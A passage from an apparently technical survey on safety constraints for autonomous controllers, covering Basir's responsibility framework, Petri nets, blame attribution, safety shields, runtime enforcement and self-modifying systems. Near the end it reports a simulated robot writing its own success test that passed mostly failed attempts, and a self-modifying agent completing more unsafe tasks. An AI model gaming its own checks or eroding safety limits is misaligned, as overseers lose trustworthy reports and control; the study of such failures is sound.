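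A small constructed example from Nguyen and colleagues has four possible actions and no difference in their immediate rewards or costs.

| Action | Policy's probability | Passes local check | Z(a) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shortcut | 16/27 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Safe dead end | 8/27 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Action with few safe futures | 2/27 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Action with many safe futures | 1/27 | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |

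The policy gives the shortcut the highest probability. A local check removes the shortcut, but the dead end then becomes the most likely action. Z also removes the dead end and ranks the policy's least likely action first.

A working robot can't average over all its futures, so VICS-G, the method Nguyen and colleagues tested, approximates the formula. It normally lets the policy's action through, but intervenes if the action repeats a move that failed or caused a collision, ends the task prematurely or breaks an explicit prohibition. When it intervenes, it ranks up to 13 candidate actions by the policy's preference, a local safety score and a rough substitute for Z, which mainly penalises repeating recent moves.

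The six settings pair each of three simulated indoor tasks with two versions of the policy, one trained mainly for the task and one also trained for safety. The tasks are picking up an object (160 episodes per method), finding one (200) and fetching one (172).

| Task and policy | Success, policy alone | Success, VICS-G | Mean safety cost, policy alone | Mean safety cost, VICS-G | Cost reduction |
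|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, task-trained | 89.4% | 89.4% | 1.656 | 1.625 | 1.9% |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 92.5% | 93.1% | 0.400 | 0.344 | 14.1% |
| Find, task-trained | 78.0% | 75.5% | 7.965 | 3.385 | 57.5% |
| Find, safety-trained | 85.0% | 85.0% | 1.120 | 0.855 | 23.7% |
| Fetch, task-trained | 48.8% | 51.2% | 15.052 | 10.779 | 28.4% |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 57.0% | 55.8% | 3.465 | 3.006 | 13.3% |

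Safety cost fell in every setting, and success rates changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. A comparison method that ranked actions only by the policy's preference and local safety cut safety cost much further, by 36% to 88%, but its success rate fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points and its episodes were shorter. A robot that stops early does little damage, so its safety cost means little without its success rate.

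The experiments support weighting futures less strongly than the table might suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues switched off only the substitute for Z, the rest of the method still penalised repeated and failed moves. Adding the term back lowered mean cost in four of the six settings, but every confidence interval for the changes in cost and violations included zero. In the task-trained finding setting, success fell by three points and cost rose. Much of the method's benefit may therefore come from remembering recent failures.

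They also tried a more direct estimate of Z on the safety-trained fetching task. At one early decision, the robot simulated four futures for each of up to three actions and chose the action that most often led to safe completion. Tasks completed without any safety cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.344).

Nguyen and colleagues list further limits. They tested the method only in simulation, and they tested imperfect execution of movements at only one level of disturbance. The method can let a dead end through when the policy's action does not trigger a second look. Their guarantee bounds the error of a single decision if the scores are accurate enough and the candidates include a good action. It does not cover a whole run, because each action changes the history and choices that the next decision starts from, and they have no bound on how the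 errors build up.

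## The case for treating responsibility as a question of what a system can reach

The step and trajectory constraints described so far omit most of the people around a system. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety relies on regulators having chosen sensible braking limits, and a risk budget relies on somebody acting once it is used up. These assumptions can stop being true over months of operation. Operators who have watched a controller work well may check it less often, and their managers may then give them other duties.

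Basir argues that these changes belong in the model because the system helps to cause them. The state in his model includes the machine, people's behaviour, oversight capacity, working procedures and the data the system learns from. In January 2026 he proposed that a system is responsible if and only if no permitted run takes it into a forbidden condition, such as irreversible harm or the loss of effective human oversight. An engineer would similarly check whether the insulin pump's reachable set contains a glucose level below 54, but Basir's state is much larger and harder to measure.

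### The Social Responsibility Stack

The definition builds on the Social Responsibility Stack, a six-layer framework that Basir published in December 2025. The first layer turns values into measurements with limits. In one of his examples, software ranks patients in an emergency room. Fairness becomes a cap on how much the rate of missed cases may differ between groups, and clinicians' autonomy becomes a rule that at most 20% of decisions may go through without meaningful human review.

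In the second layer, designers model how the hospital and the software will affect each other, for instance whether time pressure will lead clinicians to accept rankings unread. In the third, they build safeguards into the software, such as passing uncertain cases to a clinician. In the fourth, the interface tracks how often clinicians accept or override a ranking and can prompt them to confirm their choice if they seem to rely on the rankings too much. The fifth is a continuous audit of the system in use. At the top, a governance board, advised by people the system affects, can change the limits, restore an earlier version or suspend the software.

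In Basir's worked example, the audit finds that the software has become less accurate for one group and that clinicians review fewer of its decisions. The board authorises a partial return to an earlier version, sends more uncertain cases to clinicians and orders retraining.

The Stack is designed to detect problems and correct them. Its formulas start a correction after a measurement crosses its limit, although Basir also mentions acting as the limit approaches. He disclaims any formal guarantee that the system will stay within its limits. Under his stricter 2026 definition, a system that enters a forbidden condition is not responsible. If the fairness limit marks the edge of what is acceptable, and the emergency room exceeds it for a week before the board intervenes, the Stack has worked as intended but the system does not meet the 2026 definition.

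### Rasmussen's drift and Leveson's control structure

The worry behind the definition is older than AI. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work in an organisation as movement inside three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure and workers push it away from unacceptable workload, so both tend to push it towards unsafe performance. Each adjustment makes sense to the person who makes it. Unless something counters this pressure, the organisation drifts until an ordinary variation in the work takes it across the safety boundary.

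Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, turned a similar idea into an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). She treats regulators, managers, operators and software as a hierarchy of controllers. Each level places constraints on the one below and needs feedback on whether they still hold. An accident happens when constraints are missing or no longer enforced, which can occur without any part breaking.

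Basir cites Leveson's 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* and Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, but not Rasmussen, although the drift he describes is very close to Rasmussen's. He adds a formal condition. If an engineer can write down the organisation's possible moves, whether any sequence of them crosses the boundary becomes a mathematical question.

### Petri nets

Basir models those moves as a Petri net, which has *places*, which hold tokens, and *transitions*, which are events. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A transition can fire if every place with an arrow to it holds a token. When it fires, it takes one token from each of those places and adds one to each place it points to. The distribution of tokens over the places is the *marking*, and a marking is reachable if some sequence of firings produces it from the initial one.

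In a toy example, a traffic control room has three oversight posts, each under a different manager. Each manager may cut their own post to save money. The room can operate with one post cut, but cutting any two leads to a failure. In the Petri net, each post has a "staffed" place, which starts with one token, and a "cut" place, which starts empty. A manager's decision to cut a post moves its token from "staffed" to "cut".

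The net has eight reachable markings, because each of the three posts is either staffed or cut. In four of them, two or more posts are cut, so the control room is not responsible by Basir's definition. Yet each manager, considering only their own post, would make a cut that the room could absorb.

A designer can fix this by adding a place that holds a single token, a permit, which every cut must use up. After the first cut, the other two transitions can't fire, even if two managers try on the same day without knowing of each other. With this change, only four markings are reachable, and none is forbidden. Much of the approach's appeal is that the proof requires no assumptions about what the managers want or how long the room operates.

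### The traffic model

Basir's main example is a city that uses an adaptive controller for its traffic signals. The net has six places and six transitions, listed in the two columns below.

| Places | Transitions |
|---|---|
| Cars queuing at critical junctions | Sense traffic and update the controller |
| Signal timing policy in force | Apply a timing or routing decision |
| The city's reliance on adaptive control | Make the learned policy the default |
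| Capacity to give emergency vehicles priority | Reduce manual oversight because the controller seems reliable |
| Drivers' adaptation to the signals | Drivers change their routes and departure times |
| Traffic data shaped by earlier control | Retrain the controller on that data |

In the central loop, the city comes to rely on the controller as the controller applies its timing policy. Staff then reduce manual oversight, which leaves less capacity to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Engineers retrain the controller on traffic shaped by its own earlier decisions, and the loop repeats with the new policy.

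A marking is forbidden when the queue is at or above one threshold, reliance is at or above another, and emergency capacity is at or below a third. A long queue alone is permitted. A forbidden marking represents a city where an ambulance is stuck in a jam and nobody can override the signals.

The paper gives no initial marking, threshold values or computed reachable set for this net, so it can't establish whether the forbidden marking is reachable, which is the question in the definition. The written loop also has an arrow from "reduce manual oversight" to emergency capacity. Under the standard firing rule, reducing oversight would take a token from reliance and add one to emergency capacity, the opposite of what Basir describes. The arrows seem to represent influence rather than the movement of tokens.

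The net can be repaired by having each timing decision add a token of reliance and letting staff reduce oversight once there are two such tokens. Each reduction removes one token of emergency capacity and leaves reliance unchanged. As a toy example, suppose the city starts with no reliance and a capacity of three, and the forbidden marking has reliance of at least two and capacity of at most one. Two timing decisions followed by two reductions reach this marking, and a busy morning supplies the necessary queue. If staff may reduce oversight only when capacity is three, capacity never falls below two. The forbidden marking is then unreachable regardless of the drivers, the queue or the retraining, because no other event removes capacity.

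### Two theorems and a stronger claim

Basir's first theorem equates responsibility with invariance of the set of acceptable markings. If invariance means only that every run from the initial marking stays in the set, the theorem just repeats the definition of responsibility. In control engineering, however, a set is invariant only if the system stays in it from every state in the set, and under that meaning the theorem is false. For example, a car that stands 100 metres from a wall with its brakes on will never hit the wall, but the set of states in which the car isn't touching the wall is not invariant, because it includes states in which the car is too close and moving too fast to stop.

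A system is responsible exactly if its starting state belongs to some invariant set that contains no forbidden state. If the system is responsible, the set of states it can reach is one such set. An invariant set of this kind is the safe set that Hobbs and colleagues describe for aircraft and cars, applied here to a city or a hospital.

In the second theorem, Basir states that neither an objective nor a correction after the event can guarantee that a system stays out of a forbidden state it can still reach. This is true almost by definition, because a state is reachable if at least one permitted run arrives there. A penalty in the objective may discourage that run but leaves it possible, and a board that responds after the violation cannot prevent it.

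Whether the theorem applies depends on how the system is defined. The insulin pump can cause dangerously low blood sugar if it may give any dose up to the hourly formula, but not if it always gives a single dose of 3 units. If engineers can prove that a controller's objective always makes it choose the single dose, that closed loop cannot reach the dangerous low, and the theorem does not apply.

Basir goes further and writes that sustained autonomous operation "will eventually discover a path" to any reachable forbidden state. His argument is that exploration gives the path a non-zero probability over unlimited time, but that isn't enough. Suppose the chance of arriving is 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second and 1/16 at the third, so that at the nth opportunity it is 2^−(n+1) if the system has not arrived before. The chance of never arriving is

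(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/16) × … ≈ 0.58.

The chance of ever arriving is therefore about 42%, however long the system runs, and the first three opportunities account for about 38 of those percentage points. The chance at each opportunity might fall like this if operators learn from near misses or the controller's behavior becomes routine.

A system that can reach a forbidden state will eventually reach it if the chance at each opportunity stays above some fixed positive number, but this can take a long time. If the chance were one in a million per day, it would take about 1,900 years for the system to have an even chance of getting there. A city deciding which weakness to repair first therefore needs to know how likely each forbidden state is, as well as whether the system can reach it.

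The definition has two further difficulties. As with any safety property, a city can satisfy it by doing very little, unless doing nothing is forbidden. The definition also assumes a fixed net, but Basir allows a governance board to change the net. Every change produces a new reachable set, so an earlier proof may no longer apply. In the control room, the failure becomes reachable again if the board issues a second permit. A modeller could include the board's decisions as transitions, but then the board would need limits of its own.

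### Petri nets, Markov models and hybrid automata

Basir requires a suitable model to represent parallel processes and accumulating effects, and to let engineers analyse which overall conditions are reachable and rule some of them out absolutely. He thinks Markov decision processes are poorly suited to this because their transitions depend on nothing earlier than the current state and so, in his view, fail to capture repetition and history. He also objects that designers usually penalise unwanted conditions, which leaves them reachable.

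He concedes that a designer can add memory to the state of a Markov model, which answers most of the first objection. In a Petri net, too, what can happen next depends only on the current marking, which preserves only as much of the past as its tokens record. In the control room, the marking shows which posts the managers have cut but not the order in which they cut them. A marking is itself a state, so a forbidden marking is a forbidden state. The objection about penalties is also weak, because a designer can delete an action from a Markov model and so make a state unreachable, just as the permit does.

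Hybrid automata are models that combine continuous motion with switches between separate modes. Basir accepts that they and control barrier functions work well when danger depends on geometry, such as the distance to a wall. He argues that review backlogs and reliance on software are different because they are counts that depend on history. Replacing these counts with continuous variables would make it hard for auditors to see what the variables measure.

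But hybrid automata can count, as Petri nets can, and traffic control also involves continuous quantities. An ordinary Petri net has no clock, so a rule that an ambulance must get a green light within 60 seconds needs an extended net. A city can count the cars in a queue, but measuring reliance with tokens still requires someone to decide what three tokens stand for.

The better argument for Petri nets is that they are compact. With 20 managers instead of three, the control room's net needs 40 places and 20 transitions, while a list of its states would have more than a million entries. An engineer may still have to examine many of those states to determine which are reachable. Basir says the Stack does not depend on Petri nets and could use any model that meets his four requirements.

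### Blame after the event

A system that fails Basir's test is not responsible, but the result doesn't show who should answer for it. Investigators usually start from one run that has already gone wrong. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Lehmann, 2024) calls this the backward view. Its forward view covers all possible runs and concerns which components could together keep the system out of its bad states. In the control room, any two managers could do so by keeping their posts, whatever the third did.

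Suppose all three managers make their cuts and the failure happens. Lawyers often use a *but-for* test, in which they check whether the harm would have happened without one person's action. If any one manager had kept their post, the other two cuts would still have caused the failure, so nobody is responsible by this test. If only two managers had made cuts, each would be responsible for the whole failure by the same test.

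*Who Broke the System?* (2026) applies a similar test to failures in teams of AI agents built on language models. It replaces one action with the ideal one, reruns everything after it under the same policies, and checks whether the team now succeeds. The decisive step is the earliest one where this replacement leads to success, and the agent that acted at that step is responsible. The control room has no such step. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with extreme events that emerge from the behaviour of many agents. It adapts a method that looks for a single decisive error so that the method scores every action by every agent.

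Stewart's *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* gives a hiring example with the same structure as the control room. Applicants pass through three stages, and at each one the selection rate for a protected group is 80% of the majority's rate. Every stage meets an 80% minimum, but the ratio over all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Equalizing the rates at one stage raises the overall ratio only to 64%, so no single correction brings the process up to the minimum. Stewart concludes that responsibility can't be assigned here by holding people accountable for individual decisions, because nobody decided to discriminate.

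The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, can assign shares in such cases. To calculate it, we list every order in which the managers could make their cuts, and in each order we assign the failure to the manager whose cut triggers it. The second cut always triggers the failure, and each manager comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the responsibility.

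Another measure gives a person a share of 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest group whose help they need to make the difference. Each of the three managers needs one other, so each gets a half, and the shares add up to one and a half. Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025), in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*, prefer the Shapley value because it takes all the groups into account. Under the smallest-group measure, an element that matters in one small group can outrank one that matters in hundreds of slightly larger groups.

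Testing steps one at a time also goes wrong when chance is involved. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that rerunning an AI agent from an early step redraws every random choice after it. An irrelevant early step can then seem important because the rerun happens to change a later step that mattered.

In *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues distinguish the responsibility an agent could incur by a choice from the responsibility it bears once everyone has acted. Before the failure, each manager can foresee that their cut would be decisive if exactly one of the others also made one. Keeping the post is never worse for safety and is sometimes better. The managers therefore have no good excuse in advance, even though the but-for test later clears all three.

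### Dividing responsibility over a run

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to traffic accidents. At each step of the recorded run, they suppose that some of the drivers had chosen the safest action while the others did what they actually did. From the next step on, everyone drives as safely as possible. They calculate the chance of a crash in each case, add it up over the steps, and divide the result among the drivers so that the shares total 1.

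The method was tested on three crashes from US government records, rebuilt in a driving simulator. In the first, a car hit a pedestrian while another car drove alongside, and the method assigned all the responsibility to the car that hit the pedestrian. The second involved a car making a U-turn and an oncoming motorcycle. The method assigned half the responsibility to each, because either could have prevented the crash by stopping. In the third, a car leaving a petrol station merged into the path of a truck, and the method assigned all the responsibility to the car.

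A court might put more of the blame on the driver making the U-turn. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out law and convention and would need further work to handle a pile-up. Their simulations also assumed that every vehicle moves as its driver intends.

The assumption that everyone drives safely after the step in question greatly affects who is held responsible for slower failures. Suppose the three managers cut their posts in January, February and March, and the failure comes as soon as two posts are gone. After January the other managers could still have prevented it, so the January manager gets no share of the responsibility. By March the failure has already happened, so the March manager gets none either. The February manager therefore bears all of it, although the January cut was just as necessary.

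Baier, Klatt and colleagues instead hold the recorded run fixed except at the points where a chosen group may act differently. Their optimistic version assumes that every part of the system the run did not visit would have helped to prevent the failure. Either the January manager or the February manager could then have prevented it alone, so each gets half the responsibility. The table compares these results with those of the other methods.

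| Method | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one cut and let the other managers carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value over the three cuts, ignoring their order | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Niu and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baier and colleagues, optimistic version | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

All four rows describe the same three cuts. The rows differ because each method makes a different assumption about what the other managers would have done, and an investigator has to defend that assumption separately. Baier, Klatt and colleagues also define a pessimistic version, which assumes that the unvisited parts would have worked towards the failure. For safety properties, computing the optimistic shares takes polynomial time, but even deciding whether a state has any pessimistic share is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

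*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) takes account of what each agent could do. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so they would still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The cars are therefore responsible only for the remaining 0.88.

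To divide responsibility between the two cars, Mu and Najib average over the two orders in which they could join the group that does not brake. The first car's decision not to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6 if it joins first, and from 0.2 to 1 if it joins second. Its share is the average of the two increases, 0.48 and 0.8, which is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. Neither car braked, but the first bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. By the same reasoning, a manager in an organisation who had the power to prevent a failure would bear more responsibility than one who could only have tried to prevent it.

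Whether someone counts as responsible also depends on when the analysis starts. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) describes a real accident in which a driver braked for a yellow light and a lorry hit him from behind. Under the paper's definition, the lorry driver is not responsible, because no action available to him would have guaranteed avoiding the collision. If the analysis had started a minute earlier, when he could still choose how closely to follow, he might have counted as responsible.

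This problem grows when a failure takes decades to develop. In *Causal attribution in ecosystems with tipping points*, Stecher (2023) studied the western Baltic cod stock, which collapsed into a lasting state of low productivity. He measured how far each factor was both necessary and sufficient for the collapse, and attributed 75% of it to overfishing, 18% to climate change and 7% to other factors, including chance. He calculated these shares by comparing a model of what happened with simulations of what could have happened, and repeated the calculation with different baseline levels of fishing.

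## Whether a trajectory constraint can be turned into a step constraint

The hourly pump's original rule is unacceptable on all three views, but the repaired pump, which subtracts the fall still to come before it calculates a dose, seems acceptable on all of them. It checks one dose at a time and still keeps the whole run safe. Engineers can often convert a trajectory-level constraint in this way. They add to the state the past information needed to check the constraint, then restrict the controller's actions so that the enlarged state stays in an invariant set.

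### The insulin pump in two stages

The toy pump's sensor reports only glucose, so the pump has to store its last four doses. An *augmented state* is the physical state together with the memory that a constraint needs. The stored doses determine how much further glucose will fall. Subtracting that fall from the glucose reading gives the level at which glucose will settle if the pump gives no more insulin.

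The memory prevents nothing by itself. A pump that stored its doses but still checked only whether glucose was at least 54 would repeat the failing run. The second stage therefore restricts the doses. In this model, glucose never falls below its settling level, the passage of time does not change that level, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The states with a settling level of at least 54 form an invariant set if the pump always obeys

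dose ≤ (glucose − fall still to come − 54) / 50.

The repaired formula aims for 110 instead of 54, so it stays well within this limit. The table compares it with the original rule.

| Hour | Original: glucose | Original: settling level | Original: dose | Repaired: glucose | Repaired: settling level | Repaired: dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 | 3.0 | 260 | 260 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 230 | 110 | 2.4 | 230 | 110 | 0 |
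| 2 | 176 | −10 | 1.32 | 200 | 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 108.8 | −76 | 0 | 170 | 110 | 0 |
| 4 | 41.6 | −76 | 0 | 140 | 110 | 0 |
| 5 | | | | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The limit is a single-step constraint because the pump can check it using the current augmented state and the proposed dose. It also rules out no acceptable run, since it forbids only doses that make a reading below 54 certain.

Some trajectory constraints can be enforced with a memory of past doses and no model of the body. To enforce "no more than 4 units in any five hours", the pump only has to limit each dose to 4 units minus the total of its last four doses. That would have cut the dose at hour one to 1 unit, and glucose would have settled at 60. But if glucose starts at 200, the original formula can still deliver all 4 units under this cap, and glucose falls to about 30 by hour five.

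### Monitors and safety games

In the general construction, the memory is a *monitor automaton*, a machine that reads the run one step at a time and moves between a finite number of states, one of which means "violated". *Model Checking Regular Safety Properties* (Katoen, 2007) combines such a monitor with a model of the system, so that each combined state pairs a system state with a monitor state. The system satisfies the property exactly if it can never reach a combined state marked "violated", so checking the property over whole runs reduces to checking which combined states are reachable.

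Katoen's example is a traffic light that may turn red only directly after yellow. The monitor only has to store whether the light was yellow in the previous step. The light has four phases and the monitor has three states, which gives twelve combinations. The light can reach four of them, and none violates the constraint.

This method checks a system whose behaviour is already fixed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) restricts a controller that can still choose its actions by treating the combined model as a game. The environment moves, the controller responds, and the controller loses if the run ever reaches a violation. Engineers find the states from which the controller can always avoid losing, much as they deleted unsafe states for the car on a grid. A safety filter, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield, then blocks any action that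 leaves this set. One of their requirements is that a valve, once opened, stays open for at least three seconds. Its monitor is a timer, and the step constraint forbids closing the valve before the timer reaches three seconds.

According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), a controller with full information can win such a game by looking only at the current state and the environment's latest move. The most permissive winning strategy allows every action that any winning strategy would allow. A safety property with a finite monitor and a finite model can therefore be converted exactly into a step constraint. The combined state of the monitor and the model already contains all the relevant history, which also answers Basir's objection to memoryless models.

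The model may be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment could do. If it also includes things the environment could never do, the filter will block some harmless actions.

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to teams of language-model agents. A rule in the first prompt can get lost when one agent summarises the task for another. The paper proposes keeping the active rules, remaining budgets and withdrawn permissions in a signed record, and checking every critical action against the latest version. In its example, a command to delete a test fails the check and never runs. The guarantee assumes that every critical action goes through the check and that the check correctly predicts what the action will do.

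### What the memory costs

Suppose a toy rule allows a piece of equipment at most 3 switchings in any 60 steps, to limit wear. Before each step, a naive monitor looks at the previous 59 steps and records exactly when the equipment switched. The number of permitted histories, with zero, one, two or three switchings, is

1 + 59 + 1,711 + 32,509 = 34,280.

A few of these histories always lead to the same decisions as others. For example, a single switching 59 steps ago will drop out of the window before it can affect a decision. Merging such histories leaves 34,220 states. Katoen notes that every requirement of this kind has a unique smallest deterministic automaton, so no exact monitor of this type can have fewer states.

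| Monitor | States, not counting "violated" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of the last 59 steps | 34,280 | Enforces the rule exactly |
| The same with equivalent histories merged | 34,220 | Enforces the rule exactly |
| Counter that resets every 60 steps | 240 | Allows six switchings in a row across a reset |
| Timer that requires switchings to be at least 20 steps apart | 20 | Enforces a stricter rule |

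In operation, the exact monitor needs only 18 bits to store how long ago each of the last three switchings happened, and it allows another if the oldest was at least 60 steps ago. The number of monitor states matters when engineers compute the invariant set in advance, because every monitor state must be combined with every physical state. With 1,000 physical states, the exact monitor gives about 34 million combined states and the timer gives 20,000. However, the timer forbids two switchings close together even if the equipment has been idle all day.

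Some safety properties require a monitor whose memory can grow without limit. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. He expected practical rules to need only modest storage.

### Detecting a violation and preventing it

Schneider mainly studied what an enforcer can achieve by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before it breaks a rule. Such an enforcer has information only about the run so far, not about what the program will do next or would have done in other runs. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties. It also can't allow a violation that later steps might correct, because the program might stop first.

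An enforcer that can only stop the program cannot enforce every safety property. One of Schneider's examples is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens when the clock ticks, and stopping the program does not stop the clock. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, the enforcer could prevent the violation by stopping the program.

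*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the events that an enforcer can block from those it can only observe. An enforcer can ensure "no login for three time units after a failure" by blocking the login, but it can't ensure "deliver within three time units of a request" because it can only observe time passing. In general, a policy is enforceable only if every violation results from an event that the enforcer could have blocked, and a computer can decide whether the run so far can still comply.

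By this test, "glucose never falls below 54" is not enforceable as it stands, because the event that completes the violation is a glucose reading. The limit on the settling level is enforceable, because the event that breaks it is a dose, which the pump can withhold. In the toy model, any run that continues for long enough satisfies both rules or neither. The rules are equivalent only because of the model of how insulin acts, without which the pump could detect a low but not prevent it.

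An enforcer can do more if it may add or delay actions as well as block them. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), on the computers that run industrial equipment, describes enforcers that can replace, suppress and insert actions, and so enforce some liveness properties. Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, explain that such an enforcer can hold back a program's actions until the whole sequence is acceptable, and then release them. This works only for actions that can wait. An enforcer can't hold back an email and still get a reply to it, and a car can't delay braking until the whole journey is known.

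An enforcer that controls a traffic light can meet the 60-second deadline for ambulances by changing the light itself. If clearing the junction takes up to 12 seconds (an illustrative figure), the enforcer must start the change no later than 48 seconds after the request. It needs a timer for memory and the 12-second estimate for foresight.

### Requirements that resist conversion

The requirement "every pedestrian eventually gets a green light" has no bad prefix, so an enforcer never has to act at any particular second. One more second of waiting never violates the requirement, but a step constraint that always permits one more second also permits waiting forever. A step constraint that forbids waiting at some point imposes a deadline and excludes runs that the original requirement allowed. Pedestrians may well want a deadline, but someone has to choose it because the requirement doesn't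 specify one.

Requirements that compare runs also have to be replaced with stricter ones. Schneider's example is a rule about what users may infer from a program's behaviour, since what they can infer depends on what the program would have done in other runs. An enforcer can instead block all messages after the program has read a file, which prevents the program from leaking the file's contents but also stops harmless messages. A city could similarly guarantee equal treatment by making every ambulance wait exactly 30 seconds for a green light, even when the junction is clear.

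Variables the controller cannot observe create a different problem. Suppose the pump's wearer has just injected 2 units with an insulin pen without recording it in the pump. Starting from 260, the repaired formula still gives 3 units, and glucose settles at 10. To be safe, the pump would always have to allow for an unseen injection by subtracting another 100 mg/dL. Its largest permitted first dose would then be 2.12 units. If there had been no injection, glucose would settle at 154.

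A filter with incomplete information can keep track of the set of states that fit its observations and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. With n possible states there can be almost 2ⁿ such sets, so this soon takes a lot of computation. If the states in a set require different actions, there may be no safe action left.

### Controllers that change themselves

Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the controller behind a safety filter without proving the filter safe again. A pump's controller could therefore learn a new dosing formula every night, as long as the limit on the settling level stayed in place.

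The proof fails if the update changes the filter, its memory or its model. Suppose the repaired pump revises its estimate of how long insulin works from five hours to three, while the true figure is still five. At hour one it subtracts only 100 from 230, gets 130 and gives another 0.4 units. It gives two more small doses over the next two hours. Every dose passes the pump's own check, but glucose falls below 54 at hour seven and settles at about 42.

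*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes similar risks for robots that improve themselves. An updated controller may no longer respect the limits that a safety guard relies on, and a changed reset routine may leave the robot in an unsafe position for its next attempt. Restoring the previous software does not undo physical damage, such as a crushed object. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) adds that a new component for processing camera images can change how the robot maps those images to a state, which also undermines the old proof. It recommends testing the controller, monitor and backup together after every such change.

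Some evidence suggests that safety declines in practice. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that SEAgent, an AI agent that operates a computer through its screen, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks in one benchmark before it modified itself and 55.3% afterwards. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that wrote its own test of success. Of the 699 later attempts that the test passed, 91% had actually failed. The robot's final success rate was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two comparable runs without the test. That experiment measured performance rather than safety, but a faulty safety monitor could persist in the same way.

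Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a safety certificate for the current controller does not cover the controllers that will replace it. They want self-modifying systems to prove that people can still correct them after each change. Their experiment supports this only weakly. They trained one classifier up to a fixed limit and let another continue past it, then gave both the same correction. The correction raised accuracy by 0.50 percentage points in the first and 0.44 in the second, but both figures varied by more than 0.3 points. Neither classifier rewrote its own learning rule.

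One remedy is to prevent the system from altering its enforcer. Schneider assumed in 2000 that a program could not do this, and Wang and colleagues ask for the same protection for whatever approves updates. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) explains more generally that any guarantee about a change depends on something that stays stable while the change is judged.

Engineers can also include the permitted updates in the model as actions. In the toy pump, assuming that insulin works for longer than five hours only makes the doses smaller. The proof therefore still holds however often the pump raises its estimate, as long as five hours is a fixed minimum. This approach requires engineers to know in advance which updates are possible. The survey of self-evolving agents lists as an open question whether a system that changes itself without any human input can preserve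 a safety property.

For safety properties with an adequate model, the dispute between step and trajectory constraints is mainly about where to put memory and foresight. Engineers can write the requirement for the whole run, derive the step constraint from it and keep both, so that later readers can check one against the other. The set that the filter protects also serves as proof that the system cannot reach a violation, which is what Basir asks for. For the other requirements, engineers have to choose between a stricter substitute and a weaker guarantee.

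## How locally stabilising actions can destabilise a whole system

A step constraint protects a run only if the model it is based on includes everything that affects the run. Most controllers regulate one part of a system, such as a junction or a transformer, and their designers treat the rest as fixed or as a temporary disturbance. If the rest reacts to the controller, every part can satisfy its own step constraint while the whole system becomes unstable.

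### Switching between two stable settings

Suppose a machine has two errors, x and y, which should both be zero, and a controller with two settings. In this toy example, one step has the following effect:

- Setting A replaces (x, y) with (2y, 0). Its matrix is [[0, 2], [0, 0]].
- Setting B replaces (x, y) with (0, 2x). Its matrix is [[0, 0], [2, 0]].

Setting A removes the error in y and replaces the error in x with twice the error y had. A second step of A removes this new error too. B does the same with x and y exchanged, so either setting brings any state to zero if it stays on for two steps.

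If the system starts at (1, 0) and the settings alternate, beginning with B, the state becomes (0, 2), then (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0). The error quadruples every two steps because each switch comes just before the current setting would have eliminated the error.

Control engineers call this a *switched system*. To prove that a single setting is stable, they look for a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the target that keeps falling until the system gets there. A and B each have one. But if the controller can switch between them at any time (arbitrary switching), the system is stable if and only if A and B have a *common* Lyapunov function, a single measure that falls under both settings, according to *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023).

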